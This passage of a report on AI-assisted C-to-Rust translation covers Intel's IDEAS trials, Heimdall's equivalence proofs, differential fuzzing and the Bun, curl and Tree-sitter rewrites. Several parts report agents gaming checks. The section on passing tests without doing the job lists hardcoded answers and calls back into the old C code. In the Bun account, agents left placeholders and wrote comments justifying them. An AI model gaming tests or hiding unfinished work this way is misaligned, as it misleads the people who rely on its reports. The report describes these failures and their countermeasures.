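Intel ran IDEAS on the 80 projects of the second battery, which have 150 to 3,000 lines each. It tried two models, with and without the results of failed tests:

| Model | Test feedback | Tests passed | Projects that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 87.8% | 63 of 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 92.1% | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 99.0% | 73 of 80 |
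| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 99.4% | 75 of 80 |

The choice of model mattered more than the feedback. Sonnet without feedback completed more projects than GPT-5.4 with it. Sonnet completed only two more projects with feedback than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

This is better evidence than the Battery 01 scores because IDEAS translated most of these programs into safe Rust even though they allocate and free heap memory and use void and function pointers. But Intel ran the evaluation itself, some of the projects have only one test, and the tests check only defined behaviour. The figures without feedback are probably more reliable, since the feedback apparently came from the same tests that produced the scores.

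### Writing the missing tests

Old C libraries often have poor tests, and C has no standard test framework, so even good tests can be hard to reuse on a Rust translation. Intel therefore had an agent running Claude Mythos Preview write new tests for 68 libraries from the second battery. Intel had access to the model as one of Anthropic's selected defenders. Each library's tests had to exercise every branch of its C code (both outcomes of each `if`, for example), use only its public functions, and avoid undefined behaviour.

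Median branch coverage was 91%, and the median cost per library was $4.20. The mean cost was $13.20 because a few libraries cost much more, and all 68 together cost about $900. Full coverage was often impossible. In the two libraries with the lowest coverage, Arvinte and Cornelius confirmed by hand that no call to a public function could reach the remaining branches.

Intel's translations were no worse when it used these tests as feedback instead of the expert-written ones. This may be Intel's most useful result for owners of neglected libraries that have no tests.

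Tests with high branch coverage can still miss errors. They could run every branch of the program that used `pow` without trying any of the few inputs for which single and double precision give different answers. Intel's libraries were also small, with at most 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius say that larger programs would need a reliable way to divide the work.

### The libgit2 trial

In its largest trial, Intel used IDEAS with Claude Opus 4.6 to translate libgit2's official command-line program, which has about 112,000 lines of C. Intel deliberately did this without using the existing tests, to find out whether a developer could easily repair a translation that was memory-safe but otherwise unchecked.

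The translated program had about 4,600 symbols, including one group of 133 that depended on one another in a circle, so the model had to translate them together. The translation cost about $2,500, an average of 55 cents per symbol, and produced about 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks. The model never failed more than four times in a row before its code compiled.

The program did not behave like the original. `git help` worked, but other commands crashed immediately, including `git blame`, which lists who last changed each line of a file. The crashes were controlled stops triggered by a failed Rust check, not memory corruption.

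Intel then repaired the program with a coding assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took eight person-hours and about $6.50. One comparison checked whether two pieces of data had the same address instead of the same contents, so it was always false. Correcting one line fixed it. The model had also left placeholders instead of translating functions that work with files, and parts of the code that stores Git's objects were missing. After the repairs, libgit2's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave output identical to the original's on Git's own source code.

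The trial shows that a language model can write safe Rust on this scale, guided by little more than the compiler's error messages. It also shows that at least some faults in a large automatic translation take little effort to find and fix, because a crash points to where something went wrong.

Intel reports exact agreement for only one of Git's dozens of commands, which does not establish that the rest of the program works. A benchmark script that runs without crashing may still produce wrong results. The placeholders are the most worrying fault because they compile without errors and cause problems only when somebody uses the missing function. If the model had left out a security check, such as one that verifies a server's certificate, the program might have appeared to work perfectly. Eight hours is therefore the time it took to get one command right, and the time needed to produce a version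 that could replace libgit2 is still unknown.

### Do stronger models make TRACTOR unnecessary?

Wallach raised this question in his NDSS keynote because general-purpose models had improved so much during the program. He answered that translating code is hard, but producing evidence that the translation is equivalent is harder. Old programs often have weak tests, and if the only specification is the code itself, it isn't clear what "equivalent" should mean. Ultimately, TRACTOR has to persuade a team to abandon working C code and depend on Rust code its members didn't write, which Wallach calls a high bar.

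The libgit2 trial supports his view. For about $2,500, Intel got a complete program in safe Rust but had no way of knowing which parts of it were correct. The test-writing experiment suggests otherwise, because a general-purpose model produced much of the missing evidence for a few dollars per library. If that also works for large programs, better models will make both the translation and the evidence cheaper.

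Better models may well make the teams' translators redundant. IDEAS already depends on commercial models, and switching from one to another improved its results more than test feedback did. The laboratory's hidden tests and the checking tools that Galois and ForCLift are building should stay useful for longer, since a program's owner needs them whichever model wrote the Rust. Someone must also decide which of the old program's quirks the new one has to keep, and a stronger model can't decide this without knowing who relies on them. No maintainer appears to have replaced a C program with a TRACTOR translation yet.

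## How can anyone tell that the translation behaves like the original?

For a large program, nobody can be certain. An owner can run tests and feed both versions the same inputs, which exposes mistakes but can't establish that none remain. Proof is possible for small programs. In 2026, researchers proved that Rust translations of 109 Linux kernel extensions matched the originals, under stated conditions, for about $3 each. But even with a proof, someone must decide which behavior the new program should copy, because the old one contains bugs.

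### What should the translation copy?

Functional equivalence means that the translated program gives the same results as the original on every valid input. Most old C programs have no complete specification except the code itself, which doesn't show which behavior is intended and which is a bug.

*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from biostacks, a Linux monitoring tool. The tool reserves a 16-byte buffer for a program's name and calls the kernel to fill it. It mistakenly passes the size of the buffer's address, eight bytes, instead of the size of the buffer, so longer names are cut short. A translation that returns the full names is better, but it will fail a test that compares its output with the C version's.

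A translation that copied everything in the original program would copy its security flaws too. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeTrans* that some classes of vulnerability in C persist in the translated Rust. But correcting every apparent mistake is also risky, because users often rely on quirks that no test covers, as Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) points out.

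Where the C has undefined behaviour, there may be no definite result to copy. Take a C function that should report whether the sum of two sizes, neither of them negative, still fits in an `int`:

```c
int sum_fits(int used, int extra) {
  return used + extra >= used;
}
```

On most computers the largest `int` is 2,147,483,647. The programmer expects that adding 1 to it will wrap around to a large negative number, which is smaller than `used`, so that the function returns 0 for "does not fit". But overflow of a signed integer is undefined behaviour in C. An optimising compiler may assume that it never happens and reduce the whole test to `extra >= 0`. The result for 2,147,483,647 and 1 then depends on how the program was built:

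| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| C, without optimisation | usually "does not fit" |
| C, with optimisation | often "fits" |
| Rust using `+`, default debug build | stops with an error |
| Rust using `+`, default release build | "does not fit" |
| Rust using `checked_add`, which detects overflow | "does not fit" |

A tester who uses the optimised C program as the reference will mark the last version wrong, even though it is the only one that does what the programmer wanted in every build. TRACTOR's automatic scoring skips inputs that trigger undefined behaviour. For those inputs, an owner should want the Rust program to return an error or stop, whatever the C program did.

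### The project's own tests

The easiest check is to run the project's existing test suite. It covers the behaviour that the developers cared about most, and Anthropic counts moving Bun, a well-tested JavaScript toolkit, to Rust among the large jobs that Claude could take on because it could reliably check its work. Fixing failures may not take long. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) describes a translator called Rustine. When its output failed some tests, developers took about 4.5 hours on average to finish the job, using Rustine to help with debugging.

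A test suite can miss anything its writers didn't think of. For example, Reboot's interpreters failed some of the tests Reboot had not used. Model-generated tests, like those Arvinte and Cornelius used for IDEAS, can fill some of the gaps.

Tests can also run across the FFI. SACTOR and IDEAS replace the C code one piece at a time and test the mixed C and Rust program after each replacement. This makes mistakes much easier to locate, because if the tests passed before a replacement and fail after it, the fault is probably in the new piece or in the adapter that converts its data.

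Testing each new Rust function inside the existing C program doesn't make the tests more thorough. The function receives only the values that the surrounding C code passes. If no caller ever passes an empty list, a mistake in handling empty lists will go unnoticed until a new caller passes one. The mixed program also differs from the pure Rust program the owner will finally use, which needs another full round of tests.

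### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing feeds the same machine-generated inputs to both programs and looks for differences in their behavior. The old program supplies the right answer for each input, so nobody has to write it down.

Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in checking software, used this method on a parser from the Linux kernel with a known vulnerability, CVE-2024-53104. The parser first counts the items in its input to decide how much memory to reserve, then reads the items into that memory. The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the two steps. The company's engineers worked as follows:

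1. They copied the parsing code out of the kernel byte for byte, replaced only its surroundings with simple substitutes, and compiled it as a separate C library.
2. They rewrote the parser in safe Rust with the same C interface, and marked every place where the Rust departed from the C so that a reviewer could check it.
3. They built a fuzzer that gave each input to both versions and compared them.

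The first step is easy to get wrong, because a simpler version would have hidden the bug that mattered. With one very large buffer and no counting, the overflow in the C parser could not have occurred.

Suppose the fuzzer finds no differences. How much does that establish? Let *p* be the fraction of inputs on which the two versions disagree, and suppose the fuzzer draws *n* inputs at random, each independently of the others. The probability that all of them agree is

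**(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)**

If the two versions disagree on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen inputs reveal no difference falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After a billion such inputs without a difference, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the versions disagree on no more than about three inputs in a billion.

That is a strong result for ordinary use, provided the inputs resemble the ones the program will receive. Real requests are a good source of such inputs. Anthropic moved its Messages API, the service through which customers' software reaches Claude, from Python to Rust to save processor time. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Anthropic then used the existing service to verify that the new one matched it, while teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

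The bound is of very little use for inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose the two versions disagree only when a four-byte field holds one particular value. A random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of containing that value, so a billion random inputs have a 21% chance of including it. If the field has eight bytes, that chance falls to about one in 18 billion. An attacker who works out the value from the code can trigger the disagreement with a single input.

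Good fuzzers record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new parts, and make small changes to those to create more inputs. This finds many more bugs than choosing inputs at random, but each input depends on earlier ones, so the simple bound no longer applies.

Some bugs appear only under conditions that tests are very unlikely to hit. Curtail's *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs* describes an out-of-bounds write in the video software FFmpeg that went undetected for 16 years and through more than five million automated tests. It occurs only when a video frame has exactly 65,536 slices (sections of the picture). Mythos found the bug by reading the code.

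A model that reads both versions may catch differences that a fuzzer misses, and vice versa. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses to look for vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, the language-model tool BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Comparing their finds this way tends to understate the overlap. Separate experiments put it at roughly 60%, which still leaves many bugs that only one approach could find. Both tools were examining one program, not comparing two, but an owner checking a translation still has good reason to use both approaches.

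### Google's giflib rewrite

Google's security team rewrote the image library giflib in Rust in 2026, which tests this approach on code that other programs depend on. The team aimed to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities (Google, *Scaling Memory Safety*) and to find out whether AI-assisted rewrites are feasible at all (Jonkers, 2026, *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*). Google's Safe Coding team hopes to replace widely used C and C++ libraries with Rust at scale.

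The team combined automated migration with differential fuzzing, and InfoQ reports that the new library remained compatible with the old one. The fuzzer did not replace human oversight, even for a small library with a well-known file format.

An image decoder is also close to the ideal case for differential fuzzing, because it should return the same pixels every time it reads the same file. A test program can compare the two versions' image sizes, colours and error codes exactly. Damaged files take more judgement, because the rewrite is meant to change how some of them are handled. The C version may read past the end of a buffer where the Rust version returns an error.

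Software that depends on a network, the time of day or several threads is much harder to compare, because the same version can behave differently on two runs. Giflib is therefore better evidence for rewriting other decoders and parsers than for databases or operating systems.

### Checking all inputs at once

Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of actual values. Consider a C function that limits a number to 100:

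```c
int limit(int n) {
  if (n > 100) return 100;
  return n;
}
```

The C function has two paths. It returns 100 if *n* is greater than 100, and otherwise returns *n*. A checker derives the same kind of description from the Rust version, then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for any *n* that gives different results. If the Rust code is `n.min(100)`, no such *n* exists, so the checker can establish that the two functions agree on all 4.3 billion possible inputs without running them. If the model had written `n % 100`, the solver could return *n* = 100, for which the C function gives 100 and the Rust function gives 0.

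*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic testing to compare C programs with language models' translations, because the models often make subtle mistakes that ordinary tests and fuzzing can miss.

The difficulty is the number of paths. Each independent branch can double it, so 16 branches in a row give up to 65,536 paths. A loop adds a path for every number of times it might run. Many tools therefore set a limit, such as a maximum number of repetitions or input length, and check everything within it.

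A bounded check can't detect differences beyond its limit. In Wallach's password program, the shortest text that causes the overflow has eight characters, so a check of every text of up to seven characters would miss the bug.

### Heimdall

Heimdall, which Dasu and colleagues built, avoids this limit because the programs it translates have a finite number of paths. These are eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel to monitor the system, filter network traffic or enforce security rules. Before loading one, the kernel's verifier checks its memory accesses and confirms that it will finish, so a checker can, in principle, explore every path.

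Heimdall works in six stages:

1. A language model translates the C program into Rust, using Aya, a Rust library for eBPF.
2. Heimdall compiles the result and submits it to the kernel's verifier. Any errors go back to the model.
3. A set of fixed rules rejects code that bypasses Aya's safer functions.
4. Heimdall runs both compiled programs symbolically.
5. A solver called Z3 looks for an input on which the programs return different values, send different data to the user, or leave different contents in their maps (tables that keep data between runs).
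6. If Z3 finds one, the model judges whether the translation is wrong or the C program has a bug. A wrong translation goes back for repair. A suspected C bug stops the process, so that a developer can examine it.

Comparing compiled code helps when the C source has undefined behaviour, because the compiled instructions have a definite meaning even where the source may not. However, the proof applies only to the C program as one compiler built it with one set of options. A different build of a function like `sum_fits` could give a different answer.

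Heimdall also has to allow for bugs that the Rust version should not copy. One of its test programs, bashreadline, records the commands typed into a Linux shell. For each command it prepares an 84-byte record, fills in only as much as it needs, but sends all 84 bytes. The unused part contains leftover kernel data, including addresses that the kernel randomises to make attacks harder. Rust doesn't allow the program to send bytes it never set, so a correct translation differs from the original.

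Dasu and colleagues therefore prove a conditional form of equivalence. For every input *x*:

**safe(x) ⇒ C(x) = Rust(x)**

Here *safe(x)* means that every request the program makes to the kernel succeeds, and that any memory the program hasn't set contains zeros. Under these conditions the two versions of bashreadline agree. The proof therefore doesn't cover what the Rust program does when a request fails. Heimdall's rules require the code to handle the failure, but a translation could handle it badly and still count as verified. Heimdall can switch off either condition to look for bugs in the C.

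Heimdall, using Claude Opus 4.6, produced fully verified translations of 109 out of 115 programs (94.8%). It verified parts of three others and none of the remaining three. The successful translations took an average of 17.7 minutes and cost an average of $3.04 each. Dasu and colleagues also ran ten of them alongside the originals, 100 times each, and the outputs matched in all 1,000 trials. Nine of the ten were 9% to 89% slower on average than the C versions.

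The process exposed nine bugs in the C programs, and developers have since fixed eight. When a bug affects normal operation, such as the shortened names in biostacks, Heimdall can prove equivalence only after someone fixes the C code.

Ordinary coding agents did far worse without these checks. Dasu and colleagues asked four of them to translate 51 of the programs. Every translation compiled, but only 2 to 6 of each agent's 51 passed the kernel's verifier, Heimdall's coding rules and the equivalence check. This is a harsh standard, because code can break the coding rules and still work. Counting only the equivalence check, 6 to 11 of each agent's translations passed. When the agents could use Heimdall's tools and feedback, they passed all the checks on 35 to 50 programs. A model can evidently write a correct translation in most cases, but it needs something better than a compiler to find its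 mistakes.

### How far do proofs scale?

These programs are tiny compared with most critical software. Those from the largest collection average 175 lines, and Heimdall could verify only part of BMC, which has 526 lines. The libgit2 program that Intel translated is more than 200 times as long as BMC. Heimdall also stops after 50,000 paths. For threads that share data, it only compares how many indivisible operations each version contains and does not fully prove that the threads will coordinate correctly.

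Dasu and colleagues suggest proving one function at a time and combining the results. This should help with length, but each proof would need a precise statement of what the function can assume about its callers, such as whether two pointers may hold the same address. C code usually doesn't state these assumptions, as the translators found. Models may be able to write many of these statements and the proofs. Anthropic already lists formal proofs in mathematics among the ambitious tasks Claude can handle, because software can check the result.

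Galois is targeting concurrent programs with CLEAR. A correct concurrent program may have several possible results for the same input, because its threads can run in many different orders. CLEAR's name includes the word "refinement", which in this field usually means that the new program can do only things the old one could have done, though it doesn't have to be able to do all of them. Refinement also makes undefined behaviour simple to handle, since any Rust behaviour is an acceptable replacement for a C program that may do anything. This is a weak guarantee for security, because harmful behaviour is acceptable too.

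CLEAR compares the two languages using Vellvm, a mathematical definition of the intermediate code that compilers based on the LLVM toolkit produce. Galois describes CLEAR as both a formal verifier and a testing tool that compares execution traces, the records of particular runs. Comparing traces covers only those runs unless a proof extends the result to all the others.

A proof also depends on the correctness of the software it relies on. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find a compiler flaw that let a five-line program in safe Rust read freed memory. They also found more than 100 flaws in the kernel's eBPF verifier. Heimdall relies on both the compiler and the verifier to keep unsafe code out of the kernel. It examines the compiled Rust, so a compiler bug that changed a program's results would probably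 show up as a difference from the original, but Heimdall's own checker could also have bugs.

### Passing the tests without doing the job

An agent that revises its code until the tests pass may pass them without translating the code faithfully. If a function has only three tests, the agent could store the three expected answers and return them. It could catch an error and return a default value that the tests happen to accept. It could also have the new Rust function call the old C function through the FFI. A differential fuzzer would then find no differences, however many inputs it tried, because both versions would be running the same C code.

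Models also make mistakes that have the same effect but show no sign of a deliberate shortcut. Many monitoring tools let a user choose which process to watch and store the choice in a setting called `target_pid`. Dasu and colleagues found that models often declared this setting as an ordinary fixed value in Rust. The program compiled and passed the kernel's verifier, but it could ignore the user's choice and run with the built-in default. Any test that didn't change the setting would pass. Nearly half of the 152 translations they examined read a setting of this kind incorrectly.

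Owners can make such failures easier to catch. They can keep some tests hidden from the agent, as TRACTOR's testers do, and remove the C code before the final round of tests so that the Rust program can't call it. They can also put deliberate mistakes into the finished Rust code and run the tests again. If the tests still pass with a condition reversed or a function missing, they don't check that part of the program.

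## What happened when AI agents rewrote whole working programs?

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a JavaScript toolkit of more than 500,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days. Millions of devices now run the rewritten version. The rewrite fixed some old bugs but introduced at least 19 new ones. Bun still contains a lot of C and C++. Other developers have since used AI to rewrite curl and the core of Tree-sitter, a widely used parsing library. All three programs had very good tests and public source code, which the models had probably seen in training.

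### Why Bun left Zig

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, installs the packages they need and runs their tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in about a year in Zig, a low-level language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the rewrite. Sumner works for Anthropic, and an early version of its model Claude Fable 5 did much of the rewrite, so he has an interest in presenting it well.

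JavaScript has a garbage collector and Zig does not, so Bun's developers had to track which memory the collector would free and which they had to free themselves. They often got this wrong. In one bug, a JavaScript program could shrink a buffer while Bun was preparing to copy it, and Bun would then read past its end. The last Zig version fixed that bug along with several use-after-free bugs, a double free and an out-of-bounds write.

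The team already ran its tests with a tool that detects memory errors as they happen, but the tool can only detect errors that the tests trigger. Sumner considered stricter coding rules for the Zig code, but reviewers would have had to enforce them, whereas Rust's compiler enforces its own rules.

### How 64 agents did it

Sumner translated everything at once and kept the structure of the Zig code so that his team would still recognise it. He avoided the piece-by-piece approach of SACTOR and IDEAS because it needs temporary code to connect the two languages. As a result, nothing worked for the first few days.

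The work had five stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines. One rule, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes, forbids raw pointers whose only purpose is to silence the compiler's borrowing errors.
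2. Agents went through every field of every data structure, worked out how long the memory behind it had to stay valid, and recorded the answer in a table. Zig code leaves this out, as C code does, and Rust needs it.
3. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.
4. The first attempt to compile the code produced about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents at a time fixed them, one section of the program after another.
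5. The agents got simple commands to run, then worked through the test suite until every test passed.

At each stage, one agent wrote the code and at least two others only looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because an agent tends to favour accepting its own code.

One fault the reviewers found was a memory-safety bug that the Rust compiler had accepted. The new code called the C library libuv to close a pipe (a channel between two programs). Libuv closes the pipe slightly later and keeps a pointer to it in the meantime. But the Rust variable that owned the pipe went out of scope immediately, so Rust freed the memory. Libuv would then have used the freed memory and, in its final step, freed it again. The fix was to add one call that stops Rust from freeing the pipe.

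When agents caused problems, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the main run, some agents were using version-control commands that disrupted the others' work, so he banned those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying the placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

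Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that run on Bun, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, they make about 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were still failing. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, once every test had passed on all platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents for each of the 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner thinks doing the job by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, and says Bun would never have done it.

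### Bugs fixed and bugs added

By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig version. They ranged from crashes to help text in the wrong colour, and many were memory leaks, which safe Rust allows but makes less likely. Sumner does not say how many were memory-safety bugs. He also had each version of Bun build the same project 2,000 times in a row. By the end, the Zig version was using 6,745 MB of memory and the Rust version 609 MB.

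The rewrite also introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. One involved an assertion, a check that a programmer adds to catch mistakes during development. Simplified, the Rust line was:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The call to `insert_stale` adds a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page when its code changes. The assertion then checks the result. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always makes the call first. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is a macro, and the compiler removes the whole line from release builds, including the call. Page refreshing therefore worked in the developers' debug builds and broke in some projects that used the release build. A correct translation makes the call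 on a separate line and asserts only the result.

In another regression, Rust's bounds checks prevented memory corruption. Bun keeps long file names in a list, and an agent had left a temporary number in the code that sets the list's size. This cut its capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Those projects then triggered an old bug, copied from the Zig code, that accessed one position past the end of an array. The Rust version stopped with an error. The same access in the Zig version would have corrupted memory on macOS and Linux, where Bun had shipped without bounds checks.

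About 4% of Bun's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks, or about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Most of the blocks are a single line, such as a call into a C library. Android's Rust code has about the same share of unsafe code and a very good safety record. But people designed most of Android's code for Rust, while agents copied Bun's structure from a language without Rust's rules, so Bun's safety record may well be worse.

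A larger gap lies outside the Rust code. About a fifth of Bun's own code is C++, and Bun also includes large C and C++ libraries, including Safari's JavaScript engine and the SQLite database. In October 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in the C library Bun uses to decode Brotli, a compression format. The flaw affected both Bun and its rival Node.js, according to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026). Researchers demonstrated that an attacker could use it to run code, though only on one build of Node.js.

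### What the critics say

The most detailed criticism comes from Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He is not neutral either, because Bun gave his foundation $60,000 a year until Anthropic bought Bun, and Zig bans contributions written with language models, as Willison (2026) notes.

Kelley argues that Bun had so many bugs because its team rushed out features and spent too little time on quality. He points to TigerBeetle, a database also written in Zig, whose developers put in the work to find and remove their bugs. Sumner partly agrees. He does not blame Zig and writes that other Zig users do not have Bun's bugs. But he wanted to rely on a compiler instead of on everyone being careful.

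Kelley also asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of Rust that no person had fully reviewed. Tests can check a translation more easily than they can find old bugs, because they only need to detect changes in behaviour. The Rust compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that the tests used to miss. But 19 regressions got past 1.39 million checks, so Kelley is right that passing them did not show that the translation was correct.

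Security work after the merge supports him too. Two days later, Sumner fixed 36 security issues that attackers could have reached, according to the changelog *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026). It is unclear how many came from the old code rather than the translation. By July, the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and was fuzzing all of Bun's parsers around the clock. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

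Sumner writes that Bun's team was already fuzzing constantly before the rewrite, while Kelley writes that the team said on calls that it was not fuzzing anything. Both accounts could be true if the team started fuzzing after those calls.

Kelley has the better case on performance. Sumner says optimising the C++ and Rust code together produced a speed gain of 2% to 5%, but Kelley says Zig had long supported the same technique. Sumner himself says Bun's file size first shrank largely because the old code had overused a Zig feature. Kelley also asks how long the new version takes to compile, which Sumner's account leaves out.

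Sumner does not appear to have answered Kelley publicly. In an earlier comment quoted in the forum thread *bun has been rewritten in rust*, someone who appears to be Sumner accepts that Rust won't catch all of the bugs Bun had been fixing. Another developer's reply, *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), defends the rewrite as careful engineering, citing the porting guide, the trial run and the reviewers.

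### The release since July

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun in June, before other users had a stable release. Willison confirmed this by searching his copy of Claude Code, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

The stable release took longer than the rewrite. Bun had announced version 1.4 for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August. Shortly before the release, Piirainen, a long-time user, complained about broken promises in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* and counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In one month, an automated account had made 15,800 commits (recorded changes to the code), while Sumner had made 790. The compiler fully checks the 96% of the Rust outside unsafe blocks, so Piirainen goes too far in taking the number of those blocks as a sign that the rewrite failed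 to deliver memory safety. But the backlog suggests that the team could not review code as fast as its agents wrote it.

Version 1.4 uses less memory and processor time than 1.3. Bun (2026) attributes much of this to a different memory allocator and to better timing of garbage collection, neither of which required Rust.

Since then, one update in September fixed 202 issues and another in October fixed 166, though many of these may be older than the rewrite. One September fix closed a security hole that Rust could not have prevented. When a program set its own `Host` header, which names the website it wants, Bun checked the server's certificate against that name instead of the address it was connecting to. Bun advised developers to upgrade if their programs took the header from users.

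The October release added a TypeScript checker, ported from Microsoft's Go version. It passes all 51,210 official conformance tests, but the team no longer treats passing tests as sufficient. Sumner (2026) explains in *Bun v1.4.3* that the team also deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the two checkers' error messages, down to the line and column.

Reports from outside users are mostly good. The database company Prisma ran a script that leaked memory in the last Zig version of Bun, where memory use passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds. In the Rust version, memory use stayed below about 120 MB for 4,096 rounds. Allam (2026) reports in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* that his company, Trigger.dev, now runs customers' tasks on Bun 1.4.4, which includes the repaired Brotli decoder.

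*【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), from the Japanese engineering blog エンジニアノート, describes four things that stopped working after an upgrade from Bun 1.3 to 1.4. For example, version 1.4 rejected a loosely written configuration file that 1.3 had accepted. All four needed only small corrections, and some of the changes in Bun's behavior may have been deliberate.

### The Rust copies of curl

Two Rust versions of curl appeared in the autumn of 2026, neither made by curl's developers. The first, urlx, is presented as a memory-safe reimplementation from scratch. The second, from November, is a translation that is also called curl. Its creators reportedly spent $8,600 and a little over three weeks on it. Stenberg counted 185,000 lines of C in the original and 340,000 lines of Rust in the translation.

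He is fascinated but unimpressed. He argues that writing code once was never the hard part, and that the agents had an unusually easy task. Curl has thorough documentation and thousands of tests, hundreds of open-source programs show how people use it, and models have trained on its code for years.

His main objection is about maintaining the copies after translation. While the agents were translating, curl's developers merged more than 300 commits, including a little over 200 bug fixes and a few fixes for vulnerabilities. The copies had none of these. The curl project will probably fix another 200 bugs every month, and it has a community of users who report problems and developers who know how to solve them.

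### Could agents keep a copy up to date?

The missing 200 fixes are the weaker part of the objection. Stenberg grants that the copies' owners could convert curl's commits as they arrive, since there are only about 11 a day. Bun's automated account made about 500 commits a day. Even at $5 per commit, including testing, converting a year's worth of curl's commits would cost about $20,000. Some commits would need no conversion, such as those that fix a memory error the Rust version doesn't have.

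An agent can convert a fix most easily when the Rust code has the same structure as the C. It can find the matching function, make the same change and run the new test if curl's developers wrote one. But keeping the C structure also makes the translated code unidiomatic and often less safe. If the owners reorganise the Rust to remove unsafe blocks, each later fix becomes harder to convert. Sumner could plan to reorganise Bun gradually because he had no separate Zig version to keep up with.

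A rewritten copy of curl would also get security fixes late. Most of curl's recent vulnerabilities were not memory errors, so a faithful copy would share them. Each time curl publishes a fix for one, the copy has a patch gap until it adopts the fix. Epoch AI's fastest Firefox attack took 12 hours, and the copy's maintainers would have to convert, test and distribute each fix in less time than that.

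Converting commits also doesn't fix bugs that only the copy has. Somebody must receive reports of those bugs and decide which of the copy's differences from the original are mistakes. Stenberg adds that curl has kept its interfaces stable for decades, and that it will take decades to learn whether a newcomer does the same.

A Rust copy of curl also depends on continued fixes to the C original. If curl's users and developers moved to the Rust version, there would soon be no C fixes left to convert, and the copy would need its own community. Agents can keep a copy close to curl, but they do not yet give anyone a good reason to trust it as a replacement.

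Bun avoided most of this because its own developers did the rewrite. They stopped maintaining the Zig code, and their users, tests and bug reports carried over to the Rust version. Translations of other critical software will be more useful if the existing maintainers want them, but curl's founder does not want one.

### Tree-sitter

Tree-sitter turns source code into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program fit together. Text editors and many other tools depend on it, including ast-grep, which searches code by structure. For years, ast-grep's developer had wanted to speed up Tree-sitter but considered the job too large for one person. After seeing Bun and similar projects, he had ChatGPT rewrite Tree-sitter's C core in Rust.

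The first version only had to behave like the C code, which was checked using Tree-sitter's existing tests. Making it faster was harder. One attempt at optimisation produced fast but unreadable code, and at one stage a faster parser made ast-grep as a whole slower. The ast-grep project reports that the final version parses about 30% faster than the C code. In the tool's normal work, this version uses 22% less processor time but 30% more memory, and produces exactly the same output.

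This is weaker evidence for security than for speed, because the new core needs many raw pointers and unsafe blocks to accept the parsers that other people have generated for hundreds of languages. The developer also dropped features that his tool didn't need, including one that lets an editor update a syntax tree after each change without parsing the whole file again. The Rust version therefore cannot simply replace the original in an editor.

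### Microsoft's plans

In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to eliminate every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030, which was his own goal and not a company commitment. He proposed combining AI with conventional program analysis so that one engineer could convert a million lines of code in a month. After news sites reported that Microsoft would rewrite Windows, he added that it was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust. He said his team was researching tools for moving code from one language to another, and that Rust was not necessarily the final choice.

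The Bun rewrite has since exceeded Hunt's target. At Sumner's pace, one engineer would convert about 1.5 million lines in a month. But Windows has far more code than Bun, and many old programs rely on behaviour that no test covers.

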